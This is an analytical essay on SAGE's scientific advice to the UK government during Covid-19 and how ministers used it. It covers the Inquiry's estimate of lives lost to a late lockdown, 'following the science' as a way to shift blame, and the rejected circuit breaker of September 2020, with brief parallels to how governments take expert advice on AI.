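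The NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 2 week 3* summarises a broader criticism from Anthony Costello, a professor of global health and a member of Independent SAGE. He said that government asked the modellers only about slowing the spread, and that they did not examine testing, tracing and isolation, or what East Asian countries were doing. Costello was a critic from outside SAGE, and the minutes show that SAGE did discuss evidence from Hong Kong and Singapore in February. But Edmunds took part in SAGE, and his account supports Costello's central point that the modelling covered too narrow a range of policies.

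Experts advising on AI could easily make the same mistake. If they assume that no minister would ask a company to halt a training run, they may never work out what a halt would achieve. Ministers would then get a warning with no analysis of the strongest response to it.

### A narrow group of experts

Recording dissent would not have helped with the unanimous conclusion of 13 March, because everyone in the meeting apparently shared the assumption behind it. SAGE was right that Britain would have a second wave, but a second wave may do less harm if the country has used the time before it to expand testing and find treatments. Someone with experience of suppressing an outbreak might have pressed that argument.

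Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to stop questioning the views its members share. Hallett thought a wider range of disciplines and backgrounds, including people likely to dissent, would help guard against it. Vallance accepted that his and Whitty's tendency to pick scientists they already knew posed a risk to diversity. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O. He thought a broader group would have made the advice more robust.

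The narrow recruitment also had practical causes. Lucy Yardley, of the behavioural group, said there had been no time or money for a systematic search. Only people who could free themselves from work and home commitments could contribute much. Whitty warned against the opposite error of inviting every possible representative, because a very large meeting leaves less opportunity to debate the science.

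With the register of experts in Hallett's third recommendation, the government would look for advisers before an emergency instead of during one. She suggested that the register could include people able to chair sub-groups, that annual meetings could help experts in different fields get to know one another, and that a larger pool would let members rotate during a long crisis. The open calls for applications, which the government has put off, are the most important part, because without them officials will mostly list people they already know.

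It is unclear how much difference a wider group would have made in March 2020. The dominant teams also produced the modelling that persuaded the government to change course, and no outsider had better data on the British epidemic. Wider recruitment would probably have changed which policies SAGE considered more than how accurately it measured the virus's growth.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

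Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. In her statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she said the evidence suggested that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. She added that the lockdown might have been unnecessary if the government had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, when there were fewer cases.

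The figure comes from Imperial College London modelling that Edward Knock and colleagues published in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021 and Neil Ferguson later presented to the Inquiry. They fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to regional data for England, then reran it with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). So even if all the model's assumptions were correct, locking down a week earlier might have prevented anywhere from roughly 10,000 to more than 30,000 deaths.

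The Inquiry left this range out of its executive summary, which stated that modelling had "established" that deaths would have been 48% lower. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. It also pointed out that the summary attributed the whole reduction to the lockdown, although Ferguson had confirmed that in the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier.

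Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He said the main report used more cautious language and the published paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear. He also said Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence rather than one model.

The regulator's second point also affects how to divide the blame. Moving both steps forward by a week would have meant starting the voluntary measures on 9 March, a week before SAGE advised introducing them as soon as possible. To achieve the full estimated saving, ministers would have had to act before receiving SAGE's advice, not just follow it more promptly.

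Other critics rejected the estimate more broadly. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Connah's concession shows that this was a fair criticism of the executive summary. David Paton, an economist writing in UnHerd (2025), cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. He did not find it credible that one extra week of lockdown could have almost halved them.

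Paton's comparison averages many lockdowns, some of them late, so it is weak evidence about the effect of starting the same measures a week earlier, while infections are doubling every few days. But his scepticism is useful, because people were already changing their behaviour before the law required it, and a model cannot easily separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of that earlier caution. The case for acting sooner is stronger than the case for any particular estimate of the deaths it would have prevented, or for the claim that only a legal order could have prevented them.

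### How far the advisers were responsible

Two official investigations reached different conclusions about who was at fault. *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, published by the Commons health and science committees in October 2021, ranked the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing, and the advice behind them, among the worst public health failures in British history. The committees found that the official scientific advisers had proposed the slow, gradual approach and all four governments had adopted it, so it was neither an accident nor the result of ministers resisting their experts. The MPs saw signs of groupthink and wanted outsiders to challenge the advice more.

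Hallett directed most of her criticism at the four governments. She called February 2020 "a lost month" and said that by mid-March ministers had clear and compelling advice to act. She thought lockdown had become unavoidable by 23 March only because of the governments' own earlier acts and omissions.

The two verdicts are partly compatible because they concern different failures. The MPs' finding fits the dates in the minutes. SAGE did not press for general distancing until 16 March, and ministers did not reject an earlier request for it. Hallett also considered what governments should have done without waiting for SAGE to recommend specific measures. They already knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in a reasonable worst case. Even without knowing the exact doubling time, they could have expanded testing, checked the health department's assurances that the country was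 well prepared, and planned for a possible lockdown.

Hallett's general praise for SAGE's advice is nevertheless hard to apply to the first half of March, when SAGE assumed the epidemic was growing more slowly than it was and its modellers had neglected the strictest option. The advisers therefore share responsibility for when the strict measures began. Ministers bear most of the responsibility for the lack of preparation and for never making their aims clear.

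Ministers had to defend the lockdown decision in Parliament, but SAGE's design gave no one a formal duty to explain why an estimate had been wrong, even if they shared responsibility for the mistake. It could also be unclear who had given the advice. In March 2020, a public argument broke out over "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. Hallett cited the episode as an example of how having several behavioural science teams in government had led to a lack of accountability for advice.

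Ministers could have overruled SAGE, but doing so was difficult. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told MPs in June 2021 that he bitterly regretted not overruling the early scientific advice on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. He had suspected the advice was wrong but had no hard evidence against an international consensus. A minister in that position needs to know how confident the experts are and whether any of them disagree, but SAGE's minutes often omitted both.

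## Ministers' claim to be "following the science"

Until the government published SAGE's minutes, the public learned about its advice largely from ministers, who often said only that they were "following the science". Hallett counted some version of that phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences the UK government held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Ministers also used such phrases on subjects well outside SAGE's work. Inverarity (2020), in *Don't blame the scientists*, noted that they had used "led by the science" to answer questions about the country's economic prospects as well as about containing the virus.

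Boris Johnson told the Inquiry that after talking to Whitty on 28 February he realised there were "limits to the mantra", because many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. All 30 press conferences took place after that conversation, and Hallett found no sign of this realisation in the government's later communications.

The phrase "following the science" misled people by hiding the economic and political judgements in each decision and by implying that scientists had a single settled view.

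### The judgements behind each decision

The decision on the two-metre rule required ministers to weigh more than the science. On 4 June 2020, SAGE advised that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart. It stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and that two metres was not an absolute rule. On 23 June, Johnson announced that the guidance would change to one metre. Ministers could have chosen either distance without contradicting SAGE, because the choice depended on how they weighed extra infections against the survival of businesses that could not operate at two metres.

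In its closing submissions to the Inquiry, the Government Office for Science also gave the example of Eat Out to Help Out, a restaurant discount scheme announced on 8 July 2020. Ministers did not tell SAGE or Vallance about the scheme beforehand or ask how it would affect infections. SAGE's existing advice made clear that more indoor contact between households would increase the risk. Some critics thought the advisers should have objected once they heard about the scheme. The Government Office for Science replied that objecting to a policy ministers had already approved would have overstepped the advisers' role.

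Whitty told the Inquiry that "following the science" was a misunderstanding and could mislead, since ministers were rightly considering economic, social, diplomatic and operational matters too. Vallance thought ministers had probably meant to show they were listening to the evidence, but conceded that the phrase "elided the advice with the policy". Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert witness on political decision-making, called the phrase "very damaging" to ministers' accountability and said they had used it as a shield when decisions were unpopular.

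### The missing economic advice

Economic considerations weighed heavily in the easing of restrictions in England in the summer of 2020, but the government kept its economic advice private. The Government Office for Science thought this had probably made SAGE's advice especially prominent to the media and the public, but added that this was no reason to publish less science. According to the Inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the "following the science" slogan and the unpublished economic and social advice together created the impression that SAGE's advice alone had determined decisions.

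The press conferences reinforced that impression. Angela McLean pointed out that science advisers stood beside the decision-makers while nobody represented the other sources of evidence. Viewers saw a politician with two scientists and could reasonably conclude that the decision had come from the scientists.

Publication would have solved only part of the problem, because much of the economic analysis did not exist. The government had no economic equivalent of SAGE and relied mainly on the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that officials had modelled individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. They had not estimated how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Regular economic briefings for the Prime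 Minister began only in June 2020.

Lombardelli and Dominic Cummings agreed that nobody had done a full analysis of lockdown, but disagreed about whether one was possible. Lombardelli said the uncertainties were too great for reliable predictions. Nobody knew how people would behave, and an uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy, so there was no obvious baseline for comparison. Cummings said the Treasury's analysts were poor and that it "could not and would not" produce such an analysis.

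This left a gap in the advice as well as in the public record. In September 2020 a briefing paper for the Chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" for the economy, but did not analyse the economic effects of going without one. Outside economists could have pointed out the omission if the government had published the paper at the time. Treasury officials did not have to answer that kind of criticism, as SAGE's modellers did once their work was public.

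### One settled scientific view

SAGE's consensus combined a range of opinions and changed as data arrived, as it did in mid-March 2020. Calling it "the science" also suggested that the experts had a single, fixed answer. The government had presented its earlier policy as the scientific one and then had to present a different policy in the same way. Hallett found that these claims confused people about the reasons for decisions, particularly when policy changed.

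Vallance told the Inquiry that many people did not understand science as a process of testing ideas and discarding those that fail. He saw "a bit of dependency" in government, where people treated the pandemic as a scientific problem and sometimes wanted to hide behind the answer. If ministers had told the public in March that the advice was provisional, they could have changed course without appearing to have been wrong. But they would also have had to admit that they were making a judgement under uncertainty, and voters could have held them responsible for it.

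The public also could not tell which scientists' advice ministers meant by "the science", because it could not yet read SAGE's minutes. The health department, Public Health England and most other departments had their own scientists, and ministers could choose whom to consult. Downing Street's former director of communications told the Inquiry that the government had preferred its own political campaign research for messages such as "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives". SPI-B, SAGE's behavioural group, was available to advise on public messages, but Lucy Yardley said the messages tended to go ahead with very little input from the group.

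### Why politicians shift blame to experts

Political scientists were studying this kind of behaviour long before Covid. Christopher Hood, a leading scholar of blame avoidance, starts from negativity bias, the tendency to give potential losses more weight than equivalent gains. Politicians who expect voters to punish failure more than they reward success have good reason to put avoiding blame ahead of winning credit. Massey, reviewing Hood's book *The Blame Game*, notes that Hood also sees a benefit, because fear of blame discourages officials from bending rules on matters such as safety and corruption.

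Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, distinguish three strategies:

- **Agency strategies** limit a politician's formal responsibility, for example by delegating a task to another body.
- **Policy strategies** rely on procedures that remove discretion, so that the politician can say the rules left no choice.
- **Presentational strategies** use excuses, arguments and spin to change how the public sees events.

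A politician has to have the agency and policy strategies in place before something goes wrong. Excuses can come later.

*Gotcha! Coronavirus, crises and the politics of blame games* (Flinders, 2020) applied this scheme to Covid in the first months of the pandemic. Flinders called the British approach "hugging the experts" and thought it combined elements of all three strategies. Ministers appeared beside Vallance and Whitty, pointed to an expert group, and implied that its evidence had decided the matter. In an article for Research Professional News, Flinders suggested that politicians might have exploited some naivety among their advisers.

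When ministers delegate a decision to an agency, they give it power along with responsibility. SAGE had no power to decide anything, so ministers kept the formal responsibility, but the scientists could still receive much of the blame. SAGE participants could talk publicly about their own research, but the organisers asked them not to reveal the details of discussions in meetings or draw policy conclusions from the minutes. An adviser who thought a minister had misrepresented the group's view therefore could not easily say so.

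A minister who received an AI milestone warning from an advisory institute could use the same defence. If the government did little and harm followed, the minister could say the institute never recommended anything stronger, even if recommending policy was outside its remit.

The tactic can also backfire. Flinders describes a "blame boomerang", in which the expert refuses to be the scapegoat and the blame returns to the politician, who is now also accused of evasion. The risk is high in Britain because by convention ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. By mid-April 2020, more than a dozen parliamentary committees had begun to examine the government's response.

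Some evidence suggests that scapegoats protect ministers less than ministers might hope. Hood and colleagues studied about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two school examination failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They expected those in charge to deny the problem at first, then admit it but deny responsibility, and finally accept both. Events loosely fitted this pattern, and ministers took two to three weeks to accept both. In England the chair of the examinations regulator left in September 2002, but the education secretary, Estelle Morris, still resigned four weeks later. The researchers questioned whether delegation protects ministers from criticism over operational failures.

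Two examination failures cannot settle the question for a pandemic, and they involved agencies that ran a service, not scientists who gave advice. According to Times Higher Education's *The Blame Game*, Hood acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested whether blame avoidance works. Politicians may use these strategies because they seem safer than the alternatives, whether or not they succeed.

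### The first attempts to blame the advice

When Britain's death toll looked likely to become the highest in Europe, The Independent reported a worry that "following the science" would come to mean shifting blame to the scientists. In May 2020 Thérèse Coffey, the work and pensions secretary, suggested that if ministers had made wrong decisions, wrong advice could be the reason. This was close to the middle stage of Hood's retreat, since Coffey accepted that there might have been mistakes but attributed them to others.

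Scientists objected publicly. *Here comes the blame game* (Lewis, 2020) reported that Sir Adrian Smith, the president-elect of the Royal Society, urged the government that month to "stop passing the buck". Smith was not one of the advisers on the platform and could speak more freely than they could.

Coffey had a reasonable point about causes. SAGE had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and a minister who acts on a bad estimate may make a bad decision in good faith. But saying "we followed the advice" is not enough, because the minister still has to explain why the estimate seemed reliable, whether anyone questioned it, and what the government had planned in case it was wrong.

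Policy & Politics' *Just following the science* (2023), an account of research into how politicians invoked their chief medical officers, describes a similar shift. The researchers found that politicians first cited scientific advice to make their policies seem legitimate and later used it to fend off criticism. Some politicians, and some opponents of their policies, presented the medical officers as the decision-makers. This gave the opponents a reason to direct their anger at officials they could not vote out.

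### Cummings and Hancock

Cummings made the most direct accusation on 26 May 2021, six months after leaving his job in Downing Street. He told two Commons committees that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had used Vallance and Whitty as "shields for himself". According to the House of Commons transcript, Cummings said that Hancock used "following the science" so that he could blame the scientists if things went wrong, and claimed to have seen Hancock discuss this with Johnson. Cummings still thought it right for scientists to explain the situation to the public at press conferences.

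Cummings was not a neutral witness, since by his own account he had urged Johnson to sack Hancock almost every week. The committees asked him to send written evidence for his allegations by 4 June but had received none when Hancock appeared before them on 10 June. Greg Clark, who co-chaired the hearing, said that serious allegations without evidence must count as unproven.

Hancock denied the charge in *Oral evidence* (House of Commons, 2021). He said he tried to say "guided by the science" instead of "following", and that he took full responsibility for his decisions and those made in his name. He also described overruling his advisers in January 2020, when the government brought British people home from Wuhan. The advisers suggested that the passengers isolate at home, but Hancock insisted on quarantine, and the government took them straight from their planes to an NHS site on Merseyside.

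At other points in the hearing, however, Hancock relied heavily on the advice. Asked why hospitals had discharged patients to care homes without testing them, he said clinicians had warned that tests on people without symptoms could give false negatives, and that patients might catch the virus while waiting four days for a result. Asked why the lockdown had not come sooner, he said overruling a scientific consensus was much harder than challenging it. He also said the advice had been that people would tolerate a lockdown for only a limited time.

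The dispute over transmission without symptoms was the most revealing, because the MPs could check Hancock's claim. He cited a global scientific consensus that such transmission was unlikely. Clark then read out SAGE's minutes of 28 January 2020, in which the group noted limited evidence but said "early indications imply some is occurring". Hancock replied that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the overall clinical advice had pointed the other way. WHO officials had told him that reports from China might be a mistranslation. Clark concluded that Hancock might have received mixed messages, but not a consensus.

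Clark was right about the evidence SAGE had recorded, while Hancock was describing the policy recommendation he had received. Hancock said that at the same meeting SAGE had advised against testing people without symptoms. But because the evidence was uncertain, it was the minister's responsibility to choose which possibility to plan for, and calling the advice a consensus made that choice look like a scientific finding.

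Hancock's defence on lockdown also faced a challenge from Stephen Reicher, a psychologist on SPI-B. *Covid-19*, Gareth Iacobucci's BMJ report on the hearing, quotes Reicher as calling it "quite simply untrue" that an earlier lockdown would have meant overruling a scientific consensus. SAGE's minutes support Hancock more on this point than on transmission. Individual scientists may well have favoured stricter measures earlier, but SAGE did not formally advise general distancing until 16 March.

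Nobody has shown that Hancock planned to blame the scientists, but MPs can use the published minutes to check his account line by line, which they could not have done in April 2020. Publication makes it riskier for a minister to shift blame onto advisers, although it also makes the advisers' mistakes easier to find.

Cummings also alleged that others had told Johnson to keep Hancock as health secretary because he was "the person you fire when the inquiry comes along". This too is uncorroborated. If it is true, Hancock was meant to protect the Prime Minister from blame, much as the scientists had allegedly protected Hancock.

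### Defences of the phrase, and the opposite complaint

Some of those who used the phrase still defend it. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, told the Inquiry that the phrase did not risk putting too much responsibility on scientists, because they had given advice, which politicians considered before deciding. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, said "it was true to say that we were following the science". Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's First Minister at the time, called the idea "something of a comfort blanket" for society, a way of reassuring people that the government was acting rationally.

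These are fair points about intentions and, for some periods, about events. In March 2020, UK ministers acted on SAGE's main recommendations within days. Frightened people may also have been more willing to stay at home if they believed experts supported the rules. But Swann was describing how ministers made decisions in private, while critics objected to what the public heard. The phrase "following the science" left out the step Swann considered essential, in which politicians weighed the advice and decided for themselves.

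Other critics believed that scientists had gained too much influence. An article in UnHerd (2023) argued that the government had not thought seriously about the predictable harm from lockdowns, and held SAGE partly responsible. In *Following the Science*, Trueblood (2020) asked whether the government was delegating decisions that the law required it to make itself, citing an Institute for Government report that ministers had looked to science for "answers" in March 2020 instead of treating it as one input among several.

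The record partly supports this complaint for March 2020, when ministers had little besides SAGE's advice to go on. The complaint is much less convincing for the following months, when ministers launched Eat Out to Help Out without consulting SAGE and rejected its advice on a short lockdown that September. SAGE was also not responsible for calculating the economic damage from lockdowns. The government's own advice lacked that analysis, which would have given ministers a better basis for disagreeing with the scientists.

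Critics used the slogan "following the science" to support two nearly opposite complaints, that ministers hid behind scientists and that ministers obeyed them. Trueblood noted that the lack of transparency made it impossible to tell whether scientists were making the important decisions or the phrase was merely politically helpful.

### The wording in Scotland and Wales

The Scottish and Welsh governments used the phrase less often. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, said she had used it occasionally but grew increasingly uncomfortable with it. At a briefing on 23 April 2020, she told the public she wanted a "grown up conversation". She said scientific advice would inform the decisions ahead, but the science would never be exact and her government would also have to make careful judgements. Hallett cited this as an example of the right balance.

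Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, preferred to describe his government as "informed by" the science, though Welsh ministers sometimes said "following" or "based on". Ann John, a professor of public health at Swansea University, thought the Welsh government had separated advice from decisions more clearly. Nobody appears to have measured whether Welsh or Scottish listeners understood the difference any better, and many of them probably also watched the London press conferences.

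Hallett found that ministers had obscured their own accountability by repeatedly using "following the science" to justify policy, because the phrase implied that scientists had dictated the path. She found that this might also have contributed to the abuse of scientists. She recommended "informed by the science" as a better phrase, while recognising that it still leaves out the other factors ministers have to balance. She also noted that some of the devolved administrations had used alternatives, but that these too had failed to convey how much scientists disagree.

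Ministers can use "informed by" to avoid responsibility for a decision almost as easily as "following" if they don't explain what else influenced it. Hallett therefore also asked governments to explain more fully what had influenced their decisions. The UK government had done so at least once. Three days after Johnson announced the change to the two-metre rule, it published a review that set out the increased risk of infection from the change and the economic costs of keeping the rule, so readers could see that ministers had knowingly accepted some extra risk.

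## The advice for a short lockdown in September 2020, and its refusal

In September 2020 SAGE listed a short national lockdown among the measures to consider introducing immediately. Ministers had acted on SAGE's main advice within days in March, but this time they declined it and chose milder measures. Three weeks later the government published the minutes of SAGE's meeting, so ministers had to defend a decision that was clearly their own. England went into a four-week lockdown on 5 November.

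### Eat Out to Help Out

From 3 to 31 August, the government had encouraged people to eat out through Eat Out to Help Out, which took half off the price of food and soft drinks, up to £10 per diner, from Monday to Wednesday. The Treasury explained why in *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026), which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published. Spending in restaurants and fast-food outlets had fallen by 71% in May. Many of their workers were young and badly paid, and officials feared that hundreds of thousands of people could lose their jobs. In other countries that had lifted restrictions, customers had been slow to return. The Treasury wanted an "eye-catching" scheme to reassure people that restaurants were safe.

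It said it had not consulted SAGE because economic support was outside SAGE's remit and because the scheme would operate within public health rules that experts had helped to design. The second reason is weak because the rules governed how restaurants operated, while the spread of the virus also depended on how many people went to them, which the scheme was meant to increase. According to counsel questioning Boris Johnson in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023* (2023), Whitty had told ministers on 22 June that reopening indoor hospitality was already at the top end of acceptable risk.

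How much harm the scheme did is disputed. Vallance told the Inquiry that it was "highly likely" to have increased deaths, openDemocracy reported. Johnson said that nobody had presented it to him as a gamble and that he had seen no conclusive evidence that it raised R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Because SAGE had not advised on the scheme, ministers had no estimate of its effect to accept or reject, and there was no advice to publish.

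### From 17 to 21 September

By 19 September, confirmed cases had risen to an average of 3,598 a day, from 1,077 in mid-August. SAGE had already discussed a "circuit breaker", a short period of strict restrictions. The minutes of its 17 September meeting, *Fifty seventh SAGE meeting on Covid 19*, give a modelling estimate that two weeks of restrictions like those of late May could delay the epidemic by about four weeks. The delay is longer than the lockdown because infections fall during the restrictions and then take time to return to their earlier level.

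On the evening of 20 September Johnson held a video meeting on whether to intervene. *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (Johnson, 2023) lists the scientists he heard besides Vallance and Whitty. John Edmunds and Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, represented the conventional view. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both from Oxford, were there to oppose it. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, was there to describe his country's approach. Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, also attended.

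Edmunds (2020), in *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures*, put the doubling time at seven to eight days. Only about 7% of the population had been infected, and around 50,000 people had died. Letting the virus spread through the rest of the population would kill about half a million more. Heneghan told Sky News the same day that lockdowns slowed the virus only "slightly" and led to a "resurgence", according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021).

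By Johnson's account, the dissenters did not talk him out of a lockdown. He wrote that he had been willing to be persuaded, but they barely argued their case and, when pressed, seemed to agree with SAGE, and he came away more confident in its advice. Gupta complained by email the next day that she had not been able to respond to Edmunds and McLean. *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told* reports that McLean did not remember Johnson responding to the call for a circuit breaker. If Johnson's account is right, he rejected the advice even though he accepted the science behind it, but he was writing in 2023, when he had good reason to distance himself from the sceptics.

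Inviting dissenters was reasonable, since MPs and Hallett both later wanted more outside challenge to SAGE. But the meeting was private, and official records did not confirm who had attended until early 2021, so other scientists could not answer what the Prime Minister had heard.

SAGE met again on 21 September. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) lists five measures to consider for immediate introduction:

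- a circuit breaker to bring infections down to a low level
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on mixing with other households indoors at home, except within support bubbles
- closure of all bars, restaurants, cafes, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges unless face-to-face teaching was essential

SAGE expressed "high confidence" that no single measure was likely to bring R below 1, and that faster, stricter action would reduce infections sooner and prevent more deaths. It gave no confidence rating for the circuit breaker itself, and it admitted that the evidence on individual measures was generally weak. It also told policymakers to consider the economic harm. The advice was firm about speed and scale but left ministers some choice of measures, which is close to the format Hallett later recommended. According to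 a blunter paper that SAGE endorsed at the meeting and the UK government later released, not acting immediately would result in "a very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences".

On 22 September, a day after the UK's chief medical officers raised the Covid alert level, Johnson asked people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10 p.m. He kept the "rule of six", which limited most gatherings to six people. Only the advice to work from home was on SAGE's list.

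### Why ministers refused

Hallett found that the Treasury had advised Sunak to "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *11 December 2023* (2023), a transcript of Sunak's evidence, sets out the case against one. Closing hospitality would hurt vulnerable workers and an industry that had barely reopened. Two or three weeks might also be too short for the lockdown to work, and because deaths lag behind infections, ministers might have to lift the restrictions while deaths were still rising. If they were unwilling to do that, the short lockdown would become a long one. On 8 October officials discussed a clause that would end a lockdown by default, but Sunak thought this unrealistic, according to a note by his principal private secretary, Elizabeth Perelman.

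Some scientists outside government had similar doubts. One told the Science Media Centre, which provides journalists with expert reaction, that cases had risen faster in the spring than they later fell, so a break of one or two weeks might delay the next peak without making it much smaller. In October Johnson asked what the government would achieve by "smashing up the economy" if it had no idea how many times it would have to do so.

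Ministers also objected that infection rates varied widely by region, so a national lockdown would close businesses in places with few cases. Johnson wanted to give the rule of six a chance to work, and by 8 October he preferred a simple system of local tiers. As late as 20 October, Jonathan Van-Tam, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, said publicly that a national "firebreak" would be hard to justify given the differences between areas. Vallance and Whitty had described the decision as finely balanced.

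A minister could refuse a circuit breaker for these reasons while accepting everything SAGE said about the virus. The regional argument was the hardest to reconcile with the advice, because SAGE had said on 21 September that both local and national measures were needed. Counsel to the Inquiry said Whitty had warned on 11 October of a very high risk that the tiers would not bring R below 1. Sunak replied that, according to the Cabinet minutes of 20 October, Whitty thought the regional differences justified three tiers. Both accounts can be true, because tiers may be a sensible way to sort areas and still be too weak to stop the virus spreading in them.

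The economic argument was incomplete, because the Treasury's briefing left out the cost of going without a circuit breaker. SAGE's minutes recorded that economic analysis was under way, but in October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Sunak could fairly point out that SAGE's evidence was weak, but the evidence for the Treasury's alternative was no stronger.

### What the advisers heard back

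Like Lucy Yardley, other advisers had to guess how ministers had used SAGE's advice, or why they had rejected it. James Rubin, her co-chair on the behavioural group, said the group's advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Chris Williams, an epidemiologist who advised the Welsh government, said he could tell a piece of work was finished mainly because the questions stopped. Vallance acknowledged that he and Whitty could have done more to tell the sub-groups how SAGE had used their work and presented it to policymakers.

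Hallett found that the lack of feedback demotivated advisers and made it harder for them to improve. She wanted governments to set up a process for lead officials to report back to them. Such feedback could also have improved the decision in September. If officials had told the modellers that ministers feared being unable to end a circuit breaker on time, the modellers could have studied how long it would need to last and what would have to follow it.

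### The minutes come out

The government published the 21 September minutes on 12 October, the day Johnson announced the tiers. Civil Service World ran the headline *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call*, and the BBC's *Covid Sage documents* (2020) reported that Johnson's new measures also fell short of the scientists' advice. Labour called the documents "alarming", and the next day its leader, Keir Starmer, backed SAGE's advice against the government by calling for a circuit breaker.

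Some coverage went further than the minutes. SAGE had listed an immediate circuit breaker first without saying it was better than the other options, but the BBC's *Covid* reported that the experts had called it the best way to control cases. Ministers had considered the advice and adopted part of it, but HuffPost UK's *Six Times The Government Could Have Done More* said the government had chosen to ignore its scientists.

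Publication nevertheless moved responsibility to ministers, since people who disagreed with the decision could now see who had made it. Robert Jenrick, the communities secretary, told the BBC that the government had taken "robust action" that "balanced" the effect on the economy. He was defending a political judgement, which ministers had avoided doing in the spring by saying they were following the science.

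But the public could not examine the decision properly. The minutes had taken three weeks to appear, and the government withheld those of 17 and 24 September until 30 October, the day before Johnson announced the lockdown. According to *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020), SAGE had warned on 24 September that infections and hospital admissions might eventually exceed the levels in the government's planning scenarios. The Treasury's briefing against a circuit breaker stayed private. Sunak told the Inquiry that confidential departmental advice was normal and that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the official forecaster had all published plenty of economic information. That information did not explain why the Treasury opposed a circuit breaker.

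### What the delay cost

Johnson announced the second lockdown on 31 October, and it began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice. Sunak said he did not oppose it, though he questioned whether non-essential shops needed to close.

On 21 September SAGE thought infections might be doubling every seven days, which would multiply them by eight in three weeks. HuffPost UK's figures show confirmed cases roughly quadrupling over about that period, from 4,368 to 17,234 a day. Growth may have slowed because of the milder measures or people's own caution, or SAGE's fastest estimate may have been too high. Changes in testing also affect these counts. Even a fourfold increase makes a lockdown much harder to keep short. If restrictions halve infections every two weeks, reversing that increase adds four weeks.

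Hallett, in *Statement from the Chair*, concluded that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it. She called the repetition of earlier failings "inexcusable". Whitty told the Inquiry that most people would agree the November lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary, though he was asked to suppose an earlier system of tiers as well.

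Sunak disagreed, arguing that a circuit breaker had not worked when Wales tried one from 23 October. Hallett thought Wales had acted too late to reduce R significantly, so its experience is a poor test of what a circuit breaker would have done a month earlier. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, said his government would probably have acted sooner if it had been confident that the UK government would pay to support people during the closure. Sunak rejected this, saying the Treasury had guaranteed Wales extra money in advance and increased the amount on 9 October.

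Hallett's statement includes an estimate of the deaths that an earlier lockdown in March might have prevented, but no such estimate for the autumn. A September circuit breaker would probably not have prevented the third lockdown, in January 2021, because the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading by then. It could still have delayed some infections until after vaccination began in December, but ministers could not have counted on that benefit when they made the decision.

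### Scenarios mistaken for forecasts

When ministers finally imposed the lockdown, much of the criticism fell on the modellers. The government had justified its decision partly with draft worst-case scenarios, which many people read as forecasts.

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the number of cases next week. A scenario estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as how many patients would need intensive care if new restrictions began next month. Edmunds's figure of half a million deaths was a scenario, because it assumed the government would let the epidemic run. A "reasonable worst-case scenario" describes the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures.

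The lockdown was a countermeasure, so the conditions in those scenarios no longer applied. When events turned out less badly than the scenarios, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for false predictions. Whitty told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions" but that people often interpreted them that way. Hallett found that ministers had not understood the difference either. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller, said the hostility was part of a wider portrayal of modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

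A lower death toll after a lockdown does not disprove an estimate of what would have happened without one, though critics could fairly ask whether the estimate's assumptions were realistic and its data up to date. Political pressure can also make such assumptions too optimistic. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that records from that autumn suggest the Cabinet Office pressed SAGE to make optimistic assumptions about the government's ability to control the epidemic. If so, the planning scenarios may have been too mild, which would fit SAGE's warning of 24 September.

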